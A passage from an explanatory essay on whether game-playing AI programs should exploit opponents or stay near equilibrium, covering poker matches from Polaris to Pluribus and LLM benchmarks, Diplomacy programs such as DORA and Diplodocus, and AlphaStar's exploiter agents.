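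A test against one near-equilibrium opponent resembles the run-off more than the bankroll ranking, and it does not detect when a player takes sensible actions too often or too rarely. For example, GPT-5.3 reraises before the public cards are dealt almost only with its best hands. An opponent who noticed this could fold weaker hands to its reraises, but GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to individual opponents. Provost and colleagues therefore suspect that the language models are much more exploitable than their scores indicate, and propose adding opponent modelling to the benchmark.

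Other organisers have had language models play each other. *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026) reports 1,000-hand heads-up matches between every pair of six models. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 1,433 mbb/game on average. That is nearly twice what a player loses by folding every hand, so the margin reflects the other five models' weakness as much as GPT-5.2's strength. Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle also held a heads-up no-limit tournament in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes a final stage for the top eight models on a larger leaderboard and lists adapting to opponents' playing styles among the skills tested.

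A single weak entrant can still matter as much in these contests as it did in 2006. In PokerBattle.ai, which was not a heads-up event, nine models played 3,799 hands each. According to results that SweetSoftPillow reposted in *AI Poker Tournament Results*, OpenAI's o3 won with a profit of $36,691, and Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000, slightly more than the combined profits of the top three.

Two newer projects are better suited to separating adaptation from general skill. *Poker Arena* gives language models a memory of the current hand, the session and earlier sessions, and compares their play with and without it. Softmax's ladder ranks programs by their results over hands replayed with the same cards and the players in different seats, and calculates their exact exploitability in Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em.

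## Two-player matches against professionals, and why the programs did not exploit them

Professionals make fewer mistakes than the weak entrants in a computer tournament, and they look for a program's weaknesses. Between 2007 and 2017, poker programs played five well-known matches against professionals in two-player hold'em. Polaris, a University of Alberta program, played two of them and could switch between equilibrium strategies and counter-strategies. The later no-limit programs, Claudico, DeepStack and Libratus, were built mainly to approximate an equilibrium. Tuomas Sandholm, one of Libratus's two designers, had also helped to develop safe exploitation, so for Libratus at least, this was an informed choice.

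### Polaris

In the summer of 2007, Polaris played limit hold'em in Vancouver against Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. The two men played four 500-hand sessions, at the same time but in separate places. The cards were reversed between them, so Polaris held against Eslami whatever Laak held against Polaris. This duplicate format removes much of the luck of the deal. To win a session, a side had to be at least 25 small bets ahead on the combined result.

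Johanson (2007) explains in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* that the team could choose from ten strategies. Some approximated an equilibrium, and others were restricted Nash responses, which accept a limited risk to exploit a modelled opponent. The table gives the results in small bets of $10.

| Session | Strategy | Polaris's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr. Pink, a near-equilibrium strategy | +7 | Tie |
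| 2 | Mr. Orange, an equilibrium strategy for an altered game that rewards aggression | +92.5 | Win |
| 3 | A "coach" that chose among three strategies during play | −82 | Loss |
| 4 | Mr. Pink | −57 | Loss |

Before session 3, the researchers stayed up all night estimating how each of the ten strategies would have done in the last 1,000 hands. They used importance sampling, which gives a hand more weight if the strategy being evaluated was more likely to make the bets that Polaris made. They then picked the three strategies that did best against each man and let the coach switch among them.

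Polaris's loss in the session where it adapted most to its opponents is weak evidence against adapting. The standard deviation of a single hand of limit hold'em is about six small bets, so over 1,000 hands it would be about 190 small bets without the duplicate format. Even if the format removed half of that variation, luck could explain all four results. Overall, Polaris lost by about 10 mb/h, which was less than the margin for a tie. Eslami said he had played the best heads-up poker of his life and "just barely won".

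A year later, an improved Polaris faced seven players from Stoxpoker, a poker coaching website. *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch* (Harris, 2008) reports four duplicate matches in Las Vegas and two earlier ones elsewhere. Polaris won three of the six, lost two and tied one. In one match, Mark Newhouse won 251.5 small bets from Polaris while IJay Palansky lost 307.5 with the cards reversed, so Polaris won by 56. Over the four Las Vegas matches, it finished about 100 small bets ahead in 4,000 hands, or about 25 mb/h, which was the threshold between a tie and a win in a single match.

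This version did try to exploit people. Michael Bowling, who led the team, said Polaris identified which common strategy a human was using and switched its own to counter it. According to Harris, this also made it harder for players to compare notes between sessions. The Computer Poker Research Group (2008) lists papers on importance sampling, regret minimisation and robust counter-strategies among the research behind the program.

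Bowling also said there was "no question" that Polaris was playing at the level of the best humans, according to Ho's *U of A computer wins poker competition*. The narrow result is consistent with that but does not establish that Polaris was better than its opponents. It also cannot separate the benefit of switching from the benefit of better equilibrium strategies.

### Cepheus

Johanson's 2016 doctoral thesis, also called *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, distinguishes the goal of defeating professionals from that of solving a game. The Alberta group essentially solved limit hold'em in 2015 with Cepheus. A perfect opponent could win 235 mbb/game from the 2008 Polaris but less than 1 mbb/game from Cepheus.

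The evidence for Cepheus is a calculation of its worst-case loss, which doesn't depend on a match or on how good any opponent is. That loss is so small that better defence could add almost nothing in limit hold'em. To win noticeably more from a weak player, a designer would have to exploit that player's errors or choose an equilibrium strategy that happens to punish them more. No-limit hold'em programs were still far from such a small worst-case loss.

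### Claudico

Claudico, by Noam Brown, Sam Ganzfried and Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, played the first no-limit match against top professionals. The match ran from 24 April to 8 May 2015 in a Pittsburgh casino. The opponents were Bjorn Li, Doug Polk, Dong Kim and Jason Les, all specialists in the two-player game. According to *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015), each professional played 20,000 hands in a duplicate format that paired Polk with Les and Kim with Li.

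The professionals won $732,713 in play money, or about 92 mbb/game. Li won $529,033, Polk $213,671 and Kim $70,491, while Les lost $80,482. In *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015), Sandholm called the result a statistical tie, noting that the margin was less than half of one per cent of the $170 million bet during the match. Polk replied that the humans had the edge.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the result was just on the edge of statistical significance. That is a better reason for caution than the amount bet, which does not measure how much luck could have changed the result. The humans were still probably better, since a margin of 92 mbb/game is nearly twice what a professional usually hopes to win, but 80,000 hands were too few to be certain.

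Claudico combined an abstraction with unsafe re-solving. Its bets puzzled Polk, since it sometimes bet a tenth of the pot and sometimes ten times the pot. He gave the example of betting $19,000 to win $700. Polk was $400,368 ahead after the first week, but his lead fell by nearly half after Claudico changed strategy. Claudico may not have been exploiting him, since fixing a weakness he had found could have had the same effect.

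### DeepStack

DeepStack's designers, Moravčík and colleagues, ran a larger but less selective test in November and December 2016. They recruited 33 players from 17 countries through the International Federation of Poker. All described themselves as professionals, but they were not specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands online, in up to four games at once. The top three received 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars.

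Only 11 players finished. Across all players, DeepStack won 492 mbb/game over 44,852 hands, or 486 after a statistical correction for luck. Against the 11 who finished, it won 394 mbb/game, and its lead was statistically significant against ten of them. The best of the 11 lost an estimated 70 mbb/game.

The 22 players who stopped early played about 11,850 hands between them, and for the overall average to be 486 mbb/game, they must have lost roughly 740 mbb/game, almost exactly what a player loses by folding every hand. They may have been weaker than the players who finished, or some may have played carelessly once the prizes were out of reach. Either way, DeepStack won this much from them without trying to exploit them.

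DeepStack's strategy did not change during the study. Before each decision, it solves the next part of the game, using a neural network to estimate the value of later positions. To do this, it stores the probability of each hand it might hold and an estimate of how much the opponent could win with each possible hand. Neither changes when the opponent acts, because DeepStack does not need to estimate which hands the opponent holds. It therefore had no way to learn that a particular player bluffed too much.

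### Libratus

Libratus, by Brown and Sandholm, played 120,000 hands over 20 days in January 2017 against the specialists Les, Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou. Les and Kim had also played Claudico. Each player was guaranteed $20,000, and another $120,000 was divided according to how much better each did than the worst of the four.

*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) reports that Libratus won 147 mbb/game and finished ahead of every opponent. The reported p-value of 0.0002 is calculated as if the hands were independent, although both sides were changing their play. Libratus had a lower win rate than DeepStack but faced much stronger opponents, so the lower rate does not mean that it was the weaker program.

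The program had three modules:

1. **The blueprint** is a near-equilibrium strategy for a smaller version of the game. Brown and Sandholm reduced 10¹⁶¹ decision points to about 10¹². They kept all card distinctions in the first two betting rounds and grouped similar hands in the last two.
2. **The subgame solver** replaced the blueprint from the third betting round onward, or earlier when few decisions remained. It computed a new strategy after each bet by the opponent, using the exact size of that bet.
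3. **The self-improver** added missing bet sizes to the blueprint between days of play.

Libratus's subgame solver used the opponent's mistakes in a limited way. For example, a player dealt a seven and a two of different suits, the worst starting hand, should fold at once, and an opponent who keeps playing it gives up some expected winnings. Sandholm (2017), in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, explains that the solver can give back up to this amount and still be as safe as the blueprint. Libratus used this freedom to defend better against hands that the opponent was more likely to hold. The calculation requires no model of the opponent's habits.

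Libratus also randomly varied all its bet sizes by up to 8 per cent from hand to hand, so the professionals had to keep adapting to unfamiliar bets.

### The self-improver

In the first two betting rounds, Libratus usually rounded an unfamiliar bet to a nearby size in its blueprint. An opponent could profit from the rounding error by repeatedly betting a size that Libratus handled badly. The bet sizes the professionals chose were therefore evidence of where the program was weak.

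Each day, the self-improver pooled the first-round bets of all four players and ranked the bet sizes by how often the players used them and how far they were from the nearest size in the blueprint. It then computed near-equilibrium play for the rest of the hand after bets of three of those sizes. Libratus added a size to the blueprint if its calculation had come close enough to a solution by morning. Brown and Sandholm (2017) report in *Libratus* that self-improvement used about 3 million core hours, half as many as the original blueprint.

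A simplified example shows how a repair differs from exploitation. The pot is $100, and the opponent bets $150 with either an unbeatable hand or a bluff. The program has a hand that beats only a bluff. Its blueprint includes a $100 bet but not a $150 bet. Against a $100 bet, it should call half the time, so that a bluff wins $100 as often as it loses $100. Against a $150 bet, it should call only 40 per cent of the time.

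| Program's response to the $150 bet | Strong hand's average gain from betting | Bluff's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds to $100 and calls half the time | $75 | −$25 |
| Repairs its strategy and calls 40 per cent of the time | $60 | $0 |
| Assumes the opponent never bluffs and always folds | $0 | $100 |

An opponent who discovers the rounding error will bet $150 only with strong hands and gain an extra $15 each time. The repair removes that gain whether or not the opponent bluffs. Always folding does better while the opponent bets only strong hands, but the opponent can then start bluffing and take the whole pot every time.

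Libratus made repairs of this kind. It recorded how much the professionals bet and used this to help fix its own strategy, but it did not model theirs by estimating which hands they bet with or how often they folded. The repairs still depended partly on the opponents, because Libratus would have repaired different parts of its blueprint against a team that preferred other bet sizes.

Brown and Sandholm admit one exception, a variant of self-improvement that they say can be viewed as "more risky and even exploitative". In the ordinary form, the calculation gives the opponent both the new bet size and a default one. The simulated opponent can then choose which hands to bet at each size, so the program prepares for a sensible selection of hands. The variant leaves out the default size and assumes that the opponent uses only the new one.

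To limit the danger, Libratus used the results only against someone who chose that size most of the time. But such a player could later keep the size for their best hands, and the program's response would then give away too much. Brown and Sandholm do not say how much this method contributed to the victory. Overall, they say that Libratus did not exploit its opponents "to a first approximation".

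### The case against exploiting professionals

The reasons that Brown and Sandholm give in their work on Libratus and in their paper on Pluribus, a six-player program, amount to four premises:

1. A program that exploits an opponent becomes exploitable itself.
2. The opponent can change strategy at any moment.
3. Modelling an opponent takes too many hands.
4. A repair to the program's own strategy works against everyone, but a counter-strategy works only against certain opponents.

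Together, they make a good case for near-equilibrium play against strong professionals. They are less convincing as general claims about opponents.

#### Does exploitation make a program exploitable?

Changing a strategy to win more against a fixed opponent usually makes it more exploitable, and Brown and Sandholm's tests on Libratus include a small example. Deleting the blueprint strategy's rarely used actions improved its result against Baby Tartanian8, an earlier program of theirs, from −8 to 18 mbb/game. The margins of error were too large to be sure of the gain, but Brown and Sandholm say that such deletions generally help against programs that don't adjust. The deletions also make a strategy more predictable and therefore more exploitable. In the match against humans, Brown and Sandholm left them out of the last two betting rounds of each hand.

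The size of the danger varies. Unsafe re-solving relies on an assumption about how the opponent has played, much as an opponent model does. It raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb/game in one small version of hold'em but lowered it from 91 to 5.5 mbb/game in another. In the Alberta experiments with restricted Nash responses, a program could keep a useful part of the winnings while removing most of the risk.

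Brown and Sandholm recognise a "conservative family" of safe exploitation methods as an exception, but no-limit hold'em is too large for their guarantees to apply. The premise is therefore a good reason for caution in this game. It does not prove that every exploitative strategy would have lost more than it gained, especially since nobody knows how exploitable Libratus already was.

#### How often do opponents change?

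An opponent can always change strategy. How much this matters depends on how often they do and how quickly the program detects the change.

Suppose a counter-strategy wins 100 mbb/game more than equilibrium play until the opponent changes, and 300 less afterwards. Libratus's p-value implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/game over 120,000 hands, or about 200 over 5,000 hands. The fall of 400 mbb/game would therefore be hard to distinguish from bad luck until the program had played about 5,000 more hands. By then, it would have lost 1,500 big blinds compared with equilibrium play. To break even, it would need 15,000 hands of successful exploitation before the change.

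Each professional played Libratus about 1,500 hands a day, so 15,000 hands would have taken ten days. These players were paid to find weaknesses and did adapt during the match, so they would probably have changed their play sooner. Someone who plays from habit and never studies the results could use the same strategy for years, and the program would keep gaining 100 mbb/game without ever suffering the loss.

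#### Were there enough hands?

In the Pluribus paper, Brown and Sandholm say that existing methods of exploitation need too many samples to compete with human ability outside small games. The experiments in limit hold'em suggest that thirty thousand hands per professional, though a long match for a person, is not much data for a model.

| Experiment or match | Hands with each opponent | Opponent's weakness |
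|---|---|---|
| Adaptive program of Ganzfried and Sandholm | 1,000–2,000 before it profited | Lost over 500 mb/h to equilibrium play |
| Restricted Nash responses of Johanson and Bowling | About 100,000 before they helped | Exploitable for 28 mb/h |
| Claudico | 20,000 | Unknown |
| DeepStack | At most 3,000 | Unknown |
| Libratus | 30,000 | Unknown |

Collecting 100,000 hands from one professional at 1,500 hands a day would have taken more than two months. Johanson and Bowling also saw their opponent's private cards in every hand, and limit hold'em has far fewer situations than no-limit. Pooling the four professionals' hands would have given Libratus 120,000 hands, but a model of the pooled hands would have captured only the errors the players shared. So the premise is probably right for specialists whose mistakes are small.

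The case against exploiting opponents is weaker when they have large weaknesses. The 22 players who dropped out of the DeepStack study were losing enough that modelling them looked worthwhile, but they played an average of only about 540 hands each. With a few thousand hands, a program might have exploited them. A program that only chooses among a few prepared counter-strategies needs even less data, as the Alberta competition entry that beat the 2011 field showed.

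#### What is a universal repair worth?

Sandholm calls Libratus's improvements universal and contrasts them with opponent modelling, which tailors a strategy to one opponent. Universal improvements are an advantage in a match against four people, because a bet size that one of them discovers can be useful to the others. They also remain useful after the match.

But the self-improver's repairs only reduce what an opponent can gain from the program's errors, without increasing what the program gains from the opponent's. If a weak player always bets half the pot and the blueprint already includes that size, the self-improver has nothing to fix, even if the player chooses the wrong hands to bet. A strategy tailored to that player's mistakes would be useless against other people, but the program could stop using it when the player left the table.

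### A weak player who never changes

Two of the premises fail against a weak player with fixed habits, because the player won't change strategy and, over a long enough match, makes mistakes often enough to model. Exploiting the player still makes the program exploitable, but this opponent never takes advantage of that. Repairs still work against everyone, but they win little or nothing extra from someone who isn't attacking the program.

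Exploiting a weak opponent can greatly increase winnings. In limit hold'em matches of only 3,000 hands, Ganzfried and Sandholm's adaptive program won nearly twice as much from Tommybot, a weak competition program, as near-equilibrium play did. A designer who expected to meet only opponents like Tommybot would have little reason to copy Libratus and stay near equilibrium.

In practice, it is hard to be sure that the opponent won't change strategy. A professional can pretend to have a weakness, wait for the program to adapt and then take advantage of the adaptation. But if the program adapts only after plenty of evidence, the professional has to lose money for thousands of hands first. Limiting the exploitability of the counter-strategy also limits how much the professional can win back per hand.

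The designers also wanted near-equilibrium play for reasons unrelated to the professionals. Moravčík and colleagues describe approximating an equilibrium as the main goal of DeepStack and of much other poker research. Beating the professionals convincingly was enough for that purpose, and winning 200 mbb/game instead of 147 would have added little.

### What nobody measured

None of the matches shows how much more money the programs could have won. Working that out would require computing a best response to each professional, which depends on the professional's probability of taking every action in every situation. Researchers can read these probabilities directly from a computer program, but for a person they have to estimate them from a limited number of hands, most of which cover only common situations.

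A win rate shows almost nothing about how much of the available money a program won. In the limit experiments, near-equilibrium play won most of the money available against a player who always folded, but less than a twentieth of the money available against the flawed program A60. Libratus's win rate of 147 mbb/game could have been most of what was available or a small part of it.

The matches were not controlled experiments either. Carnegie Mellon's result improved by about 239 mbb/game between Claudico and Libratus, from a loss of 92 to a win of 147, but several things had changed. The blueprint and the subgame solver were different, the self-improver was new, and two of the four opponents had been replaced. Nobody played a second match with the self-improver switched off or with an exploitative program in Libratus's place, so we can't tell from the victory whether exploitation would have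 won more.

Moravčík and colleagues published the hands from the DeepStack study, which would let others try to model the players. But each person played no more than 3,000 hands, which is probably enough to reveal only large and common errors.

### Two-player programs in 2026

The leading public no-limit program still does not exploit its opponents. GTO Wizard AI computes its strategy during play, as DeepStack does, and learned by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself. Provost and colleagues, who work for the company that makes it, call it the strongest no-limit program and say its exploitability is close to zero. The claim that it is the strongest rests on its 2022 defeat of Slumbot by 194 mbb/game, not on a match against Libratus or DeepStack. The game is too large for anyone to check the exploitability claim exactly.

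Language models are getting closer to matching GTO Wizard AI. *PokerSkill* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model expert poker skills without training it or letting it consult an equilibrium solver. With this help, GPT-5.5 lost to GTO Wizard AI by 57 ± 21 mbb/game, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost by 80 ± 29. Claude Opus 4.6 had lost by 204 in the earlier benchmark without PokerSkill.

Both models lost less than Slumbot did, and *PokerSkill* presents this as evidence of competitive play. They might still lose to Slumbot, since a program can do well against one opponent and badly against another. It is still unknown how much a program could win by adjusting to these models, or how much one could have won by adjusting to the professionals who played Libratus.

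## Games with more than two players

The guarantee behind equilibrium play in two-player poker depends on having a single opponent, whose losses all go to the equilibrium player. With three or more players, one opponent's losses may go to another, even if the payoffs still add up to zero. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. A player who uses their strategy from the set can do badly if the others don't use theirs.

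### Equilibria that do not fit together

In the Lemonade Stand Game, three players each choose one of twelve positions around an island, arranged like the hours on a clock. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) gives the payoffs. A player alone at a position earns the sum of the distances to the next stand in each direction. If two players share a position, they earn 6 each and the third earns 12. If all three share a position, each earns 8. The three payoffs always add up to 24.

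Stands at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock form an equilibrium. Each player earns 8, and none of them can earn more by moving alone. Stands at 1, 5 and 9 or at 3, 7 and 11 also form equilibria. If each player computes an equilibrium separately, they may pick different ones. For example, Alice may choose 12, Bob 1 and Candy 11. Alice is then between the other two and earns 2, the lowest payoff in the game, while they earn 11 each. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player cannot lose out because the two players picked different equilibria.

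Alice can still guarantee herself an average of at least 6, wherever the others stand, by picking a position at random with equal probability. She can't guarantee more, because the others can hold her to 6 by standing opposite each other. That is less than the 8 she earns in the equilibria above. In a two-player zero-sum game, the most she could guarantee would equal her equilibrium payoff.

Nine teams entered programs in each of the first two competitions, held in 2009 and 2010. In a preliminary experiment, a program that never moved had beaten a variety of sophisticated ones. Such a program would lose heavily at rock-paper-scissors, but in this game an opponent can profit by settling opposite the stationary player, since the pair then share 18 and the third player earns 6. Random play would produce such a pair in about 23 per cent of rounds, but Zinkevich and colleagues found one in 68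 per cent of rounds in the first competition and 97 per cent in the second.

Modelling opponents helped here too, though partly as a way to find a partner. Littman and co-workers describe a model that estimates how sophisticated a group of players is and computes a best response to that group. The model explains which strategies won the 2011 competition.

### When one player's mistake enriches another

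In a game against a single opponent, the opponent's mistakes can never hurt an equilibrium player. A three-player poker hand shows why this isn't true with more opponents. The pot holds $600 and one card is still to come. Ann has the best hand and bets $100. Ben, who has a 20 per cent chance of drawing a winning card, calls. Cal has a 10 per cent chance, from different cards, and must call or fold. There is no more betting after that. The table gives each player's average result from this point.

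| Player | If Cal folds | If Cal calls | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $540 | $530 | −$10 |
| Ben | $60 | $80 | +$20 |
| Cal | $0 | −$10 | −$10 |

Cal's call is a mistake, since he pays $100 for a 10 per cent chance at a $900 pot. But Ann also loses $10, because Cal sometimes wins a pot that she would otherwise have won, and his extra $100 does not quite make up for it. Ben gains what they both lose, without doing anything. Ann therefore cannot count on profiting from weak players just by playing well.

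### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm designed Pluribus to beat people consistently at six-player no-limit hold'em, including elite professionals, rather than to reach an equilibrium. It did beat professionals, but its algorithms have not been proven to reach an equilibrium outside two-player zero-sum games, and Brown and Sandholm report no measurement of how far Pluribus is from one. Pluribus is still often described as an equilibrium player, which is more than they claim. A comment on *Let's Read*, an online summary of the research, attributes success like that of Pluribus to playing "something close to an equilibrium" against people who rarely collude.

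Nobody knows an efficient way to find an equilibrium in a general game with three or more players, even when the payoffs add up to zero. The Lemonade Stand Game also shows that playing an equilibrium strategy might not be wise even if somebody found one.

Even with six players, counterfactual regret minimisation, the self-play method behind the two-player programs, guarantees that its average result over training matches that of the best single fixed strategy in hindsight. This guarantee applies only to play against copies of itself, so it does not limit how much Pluribus could lose to five unfamiliar opponents.

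#### The blueprint and the search

Brown and Sandholm computed Pluribus's blueprint strategy for the whole game by self-play, without any human data. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server, and they estimated its cloud computing cost at about $144. Pluribus usually follows this blueprint in the first of the four betting rounds. In later rounds, it searches for a better strategy during play.

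The search has to estimate which cards the other players hold. According to the supplementary materials for *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), Pluribus assumes that they have acted as it would have in their place, a method called unsafe re-solving. Brown and Sandholm reduced the danger of this method by always starting the search at the beginning of the current betting round and allowing that opponents might have played that round differently.

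Early in a hand, the search cannot reach the end of the game, so it has to rely on an assumption about later play. If it assumed a single fixed strategy, it could rate several choices as equally good, as with heads and tails in the re-solving example, and the program might choose one that a real opponent could exploit.

Pluribus avoids this by letting every remaining player, including itself, choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand:

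- the blueprint
- the blueprint with the probability of folding multiplied by five
- the blueprint with the probability of calling multiplied by five
- the blueprint with the probability of raising multiplied by five

In the last three continuations, the program rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. For example, if the blueprint folds 50 per cent of the time, calls 25 per cent and raises 25 per cent, the version biased toward calling folds 25 per cent of the time, calls 62.5 per cent and raises 12.5 per cent. Players can also mix the four continuations. An unbalanced strategy does badly in the search because the simulated opponents can switch to a continuation that punishes it. In an earlier two-player program, only the opponent had this choice, which made the program too defensive.

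These continuations are not opponent models, because Pluribus uses the same four against everyone. It does not learn from one hand to the next or identify its opponents. Brown and Sandholm left out adaptation for the same reasons as in the two-player matches.

### How strong is the evidence for Pluribus?

Brown and Sandholm ran two experiments. In one, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days with five professionals from a pool of 13, each of whom had won at least $1 million at poker. The professionals divided $50,000 according to their results. They knew which player was the program, and each human kept the same alias throughout, so the players could study each other's habits. In the other, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus.

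| Experiment | Pluribus's average, mbb/game | Standard error | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy with five professionals | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Five copies against one professional | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |
| – against Elias | 40 | 22 | 0.033 |
| – against Ferguson | 25 | 20 | 0.107 |

Both overall results pass the usual 5 per cent threshold in a one-tailed test of whether Pluribus was profitable. The size of its advantage is much less certain. The two-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is about −1 to 97 mbb/game for the first experiment, which just includes zero, and about 3 to 61 for the second. Still, luck alone is unlikely to produce two separate results this good. Their combined p-value by Fisher's method is about 0.003.

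The experiments provide good evidence that Pluribus was better than these professionals as a group, but not that it was better than each of them. Six of the 13 in the first experiment finished with a profit, though the standard errors on individual results (86 to 515 mbb/game) were too large to rank anyone. A 12-day match also doesn't show whether someone with more time could find a serious weakness in Pluribus.

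The match between one copy of Pluribus and five humans is the more important test, though its result is less certain. When five copies play one human, the copies all follow the same strategy, which could help them if it works best among players who share it. A single copy playing five humans can't benefit this way. Pluribus won in both formats, which suggests that its success doesn't depend on other players using the same strategy.

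Six-player poker may suit this approach unusually well. The rules forbid players from cooperating, and most players fold at their first decision, so hands rarely involve all six for long.

### Self-play in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can move, hold its ground, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. All units are equally strong, so support is essential, and *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that no player can win without help from others. In the no-press version, players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

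If a game ends without a winner, a common scoring rule splits one point among the players in proportion to the square of each player's number of supply centres. Seven equally good players would each average 1/7 of a point, or 14.3 per cent.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program named DORA entirely by self-play. On each turn, DORA approximates an equilibrium among a small set of promising actions, using a neural network to evaluate the positions they lead to. They first tested it in a two-player version, France against Austria. Top human players could practise against DORA as often as they liked before the official games. DORA scored 87 per cent over 26 games, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck.

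Even there, a program trained only to beat DORA won 90.5 per cent of games against it. As with Polaris, human opponents had not found the weakness.

In seven-player Diplomacy, the team placed one program among six copies of another. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DipNet, which learned to imitate human play from more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot combines this kind of imitation with a one-turn search. The last program in the table started with networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play.

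| One copy of | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |
| Self-play from human games | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

Against six DipNets, DORA scored more than an equal share, but less than half of what SearchBot scored against them. When DORA and SearchBot played each other, the result depended on which program was in the majority. One DORA scored less than an equal share against six SearchBots, and one SearchBot scored almost nothing against six DORAs.

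Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA had probably approached an equilibrium very different from the one people play. Suppose two allies can capture a province if either one attacks and the other supports. Either division of roles works if both expect it, but the plan fails if both attack or both support. A population can settle on either division, and a newcomer used to the other will do badly. The same problem arose between two DORAs trained separately by the same method, which scored only 7.5 and 3.2 per cent when each played against six copies of the other.

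### Diplodocus

A program that has to play with people therefore needs some information about how people play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, started with a model that imitates human games. Their program, Diplodocus, plans as though each player maximizes

expected score − λ · (distance from the human model)

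The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If τ(a) is the probability that the human model chooses action a, and Q(a) is the action's expected score, a long enough search gives a probability proportional to

τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose one action 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, but the rarer action is worth an extra 0.02 points. With λ = 0.1, the formula raises the probability of the better action from 10 to only 12 per cent. With λ = 0.01 the probability rises to 45 per cent, and with λ = 0.0001 the better action is practically certain.

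Diplodocus treats the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ. Types with a high λ stay close to the human model, while types with a low λ look harder for the best move. After the first turn, Diplodocus chooses its own action with λ = 0.0001, which nearly maximizes its score against this population. Like a restricted Nash response, this method allows for errors in the model. But a restricted Nash response lets the opponent ignore the model in a fixed share of hands, while Diplodocus assumes people will depart from the model when they have something to gain.

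### The tournament with people

The researchers then held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and all players were anonymous. The programs were DORA, two versions of Diplodocus, and BRBot, which approximates a best response to the human model. In training, Diplodocus-High kept all players closer to the human model than Diplodocus-Low did.

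| Player | Rank | Average score | Standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 | 50 |
| Highest-ranked human | 2 | 25% | 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 | 50 |

The ranks cover the 43 participants who played at least five games and come from ratings that adjust for the strength of opponents and the starting country. DORA scored 14 percentage points less than Diplodocus-High, a gap nearly three times its standard error. This is fairly strong evidence that self-play alone was not enough.

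The other comparisons are weaker. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results don't conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or than BRBot. Its lead over BRBot was 4 percentage points, with a standard error of nearly 6. The contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The players received an hourly wage, so they had no financial reason to win.

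In a separate test among programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 per cent and BRBot scored 18 per cent, with standard errors of 1 percentage point. But five of the eight programs in the test population used the same planning method as Diplodocus, which may have favoured it.

### What the human model is for

In two-player poker, an opponent model is useful only for winning more from the opponent's mistakes. In Diplomacy, a good model of people also helps a player cooperate, because cooperation requires predicting what others will do. Supporting a neighbour's attack achieves nothing unless the neighbour makes that attack, and a signal works only if the other player understands it.

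BRBot also had a human model, but used it only to find the best response. Three expert players reviewed games by all four programs without knowing which was which. Two rated BRBot's ability to cooperate as poor. The third thought it signalled friendship to every neighbour at once, which gave them no information. One expert thought it succeeded mostly when its neighbours made severe mistakes.

All three experts picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with. But they disagreed sharply about Diplodocus-Low, which one called exceptional and another called very weak. The expert who admired it most also found that what led it to change alliances was predictable, and thought an opponent might be able to exploit this.

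## Exploiter agents in AlphaStar's training

A Diplomacy program benefits from a model of how people play because it has to cooperate with them. StarCraft II is a contest between two players and offers no such benefit. DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, never modelled the habits of a particular opponent, but exploitation was still central to how it learned. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a training population that included agents whose only task was to find and attack the weaknesses of the others.

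Each player in StarCraft II starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings and an army. A player who loses all their buildings loses the game. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they must scout to learn what the opponent is preparing. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. In a game of about ten minutes, an agent takes thousands of actions, each chosen from about 10²⁶ possibilities.

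### Strategies that beat one another in cycles

Suppose a player has only three plans. Attacking early beats expanding, because a player who has spent everything on new bases has few soldiers. Defending beats attacking early. Expanding beats defending, because the expanding player soon has a much larger income. The table gives the win rate of each plan in the left column.

| Plan | Against Attack | Against Expand | Against Defend |
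|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Expand | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Defend | 80% | 20% | 50% |

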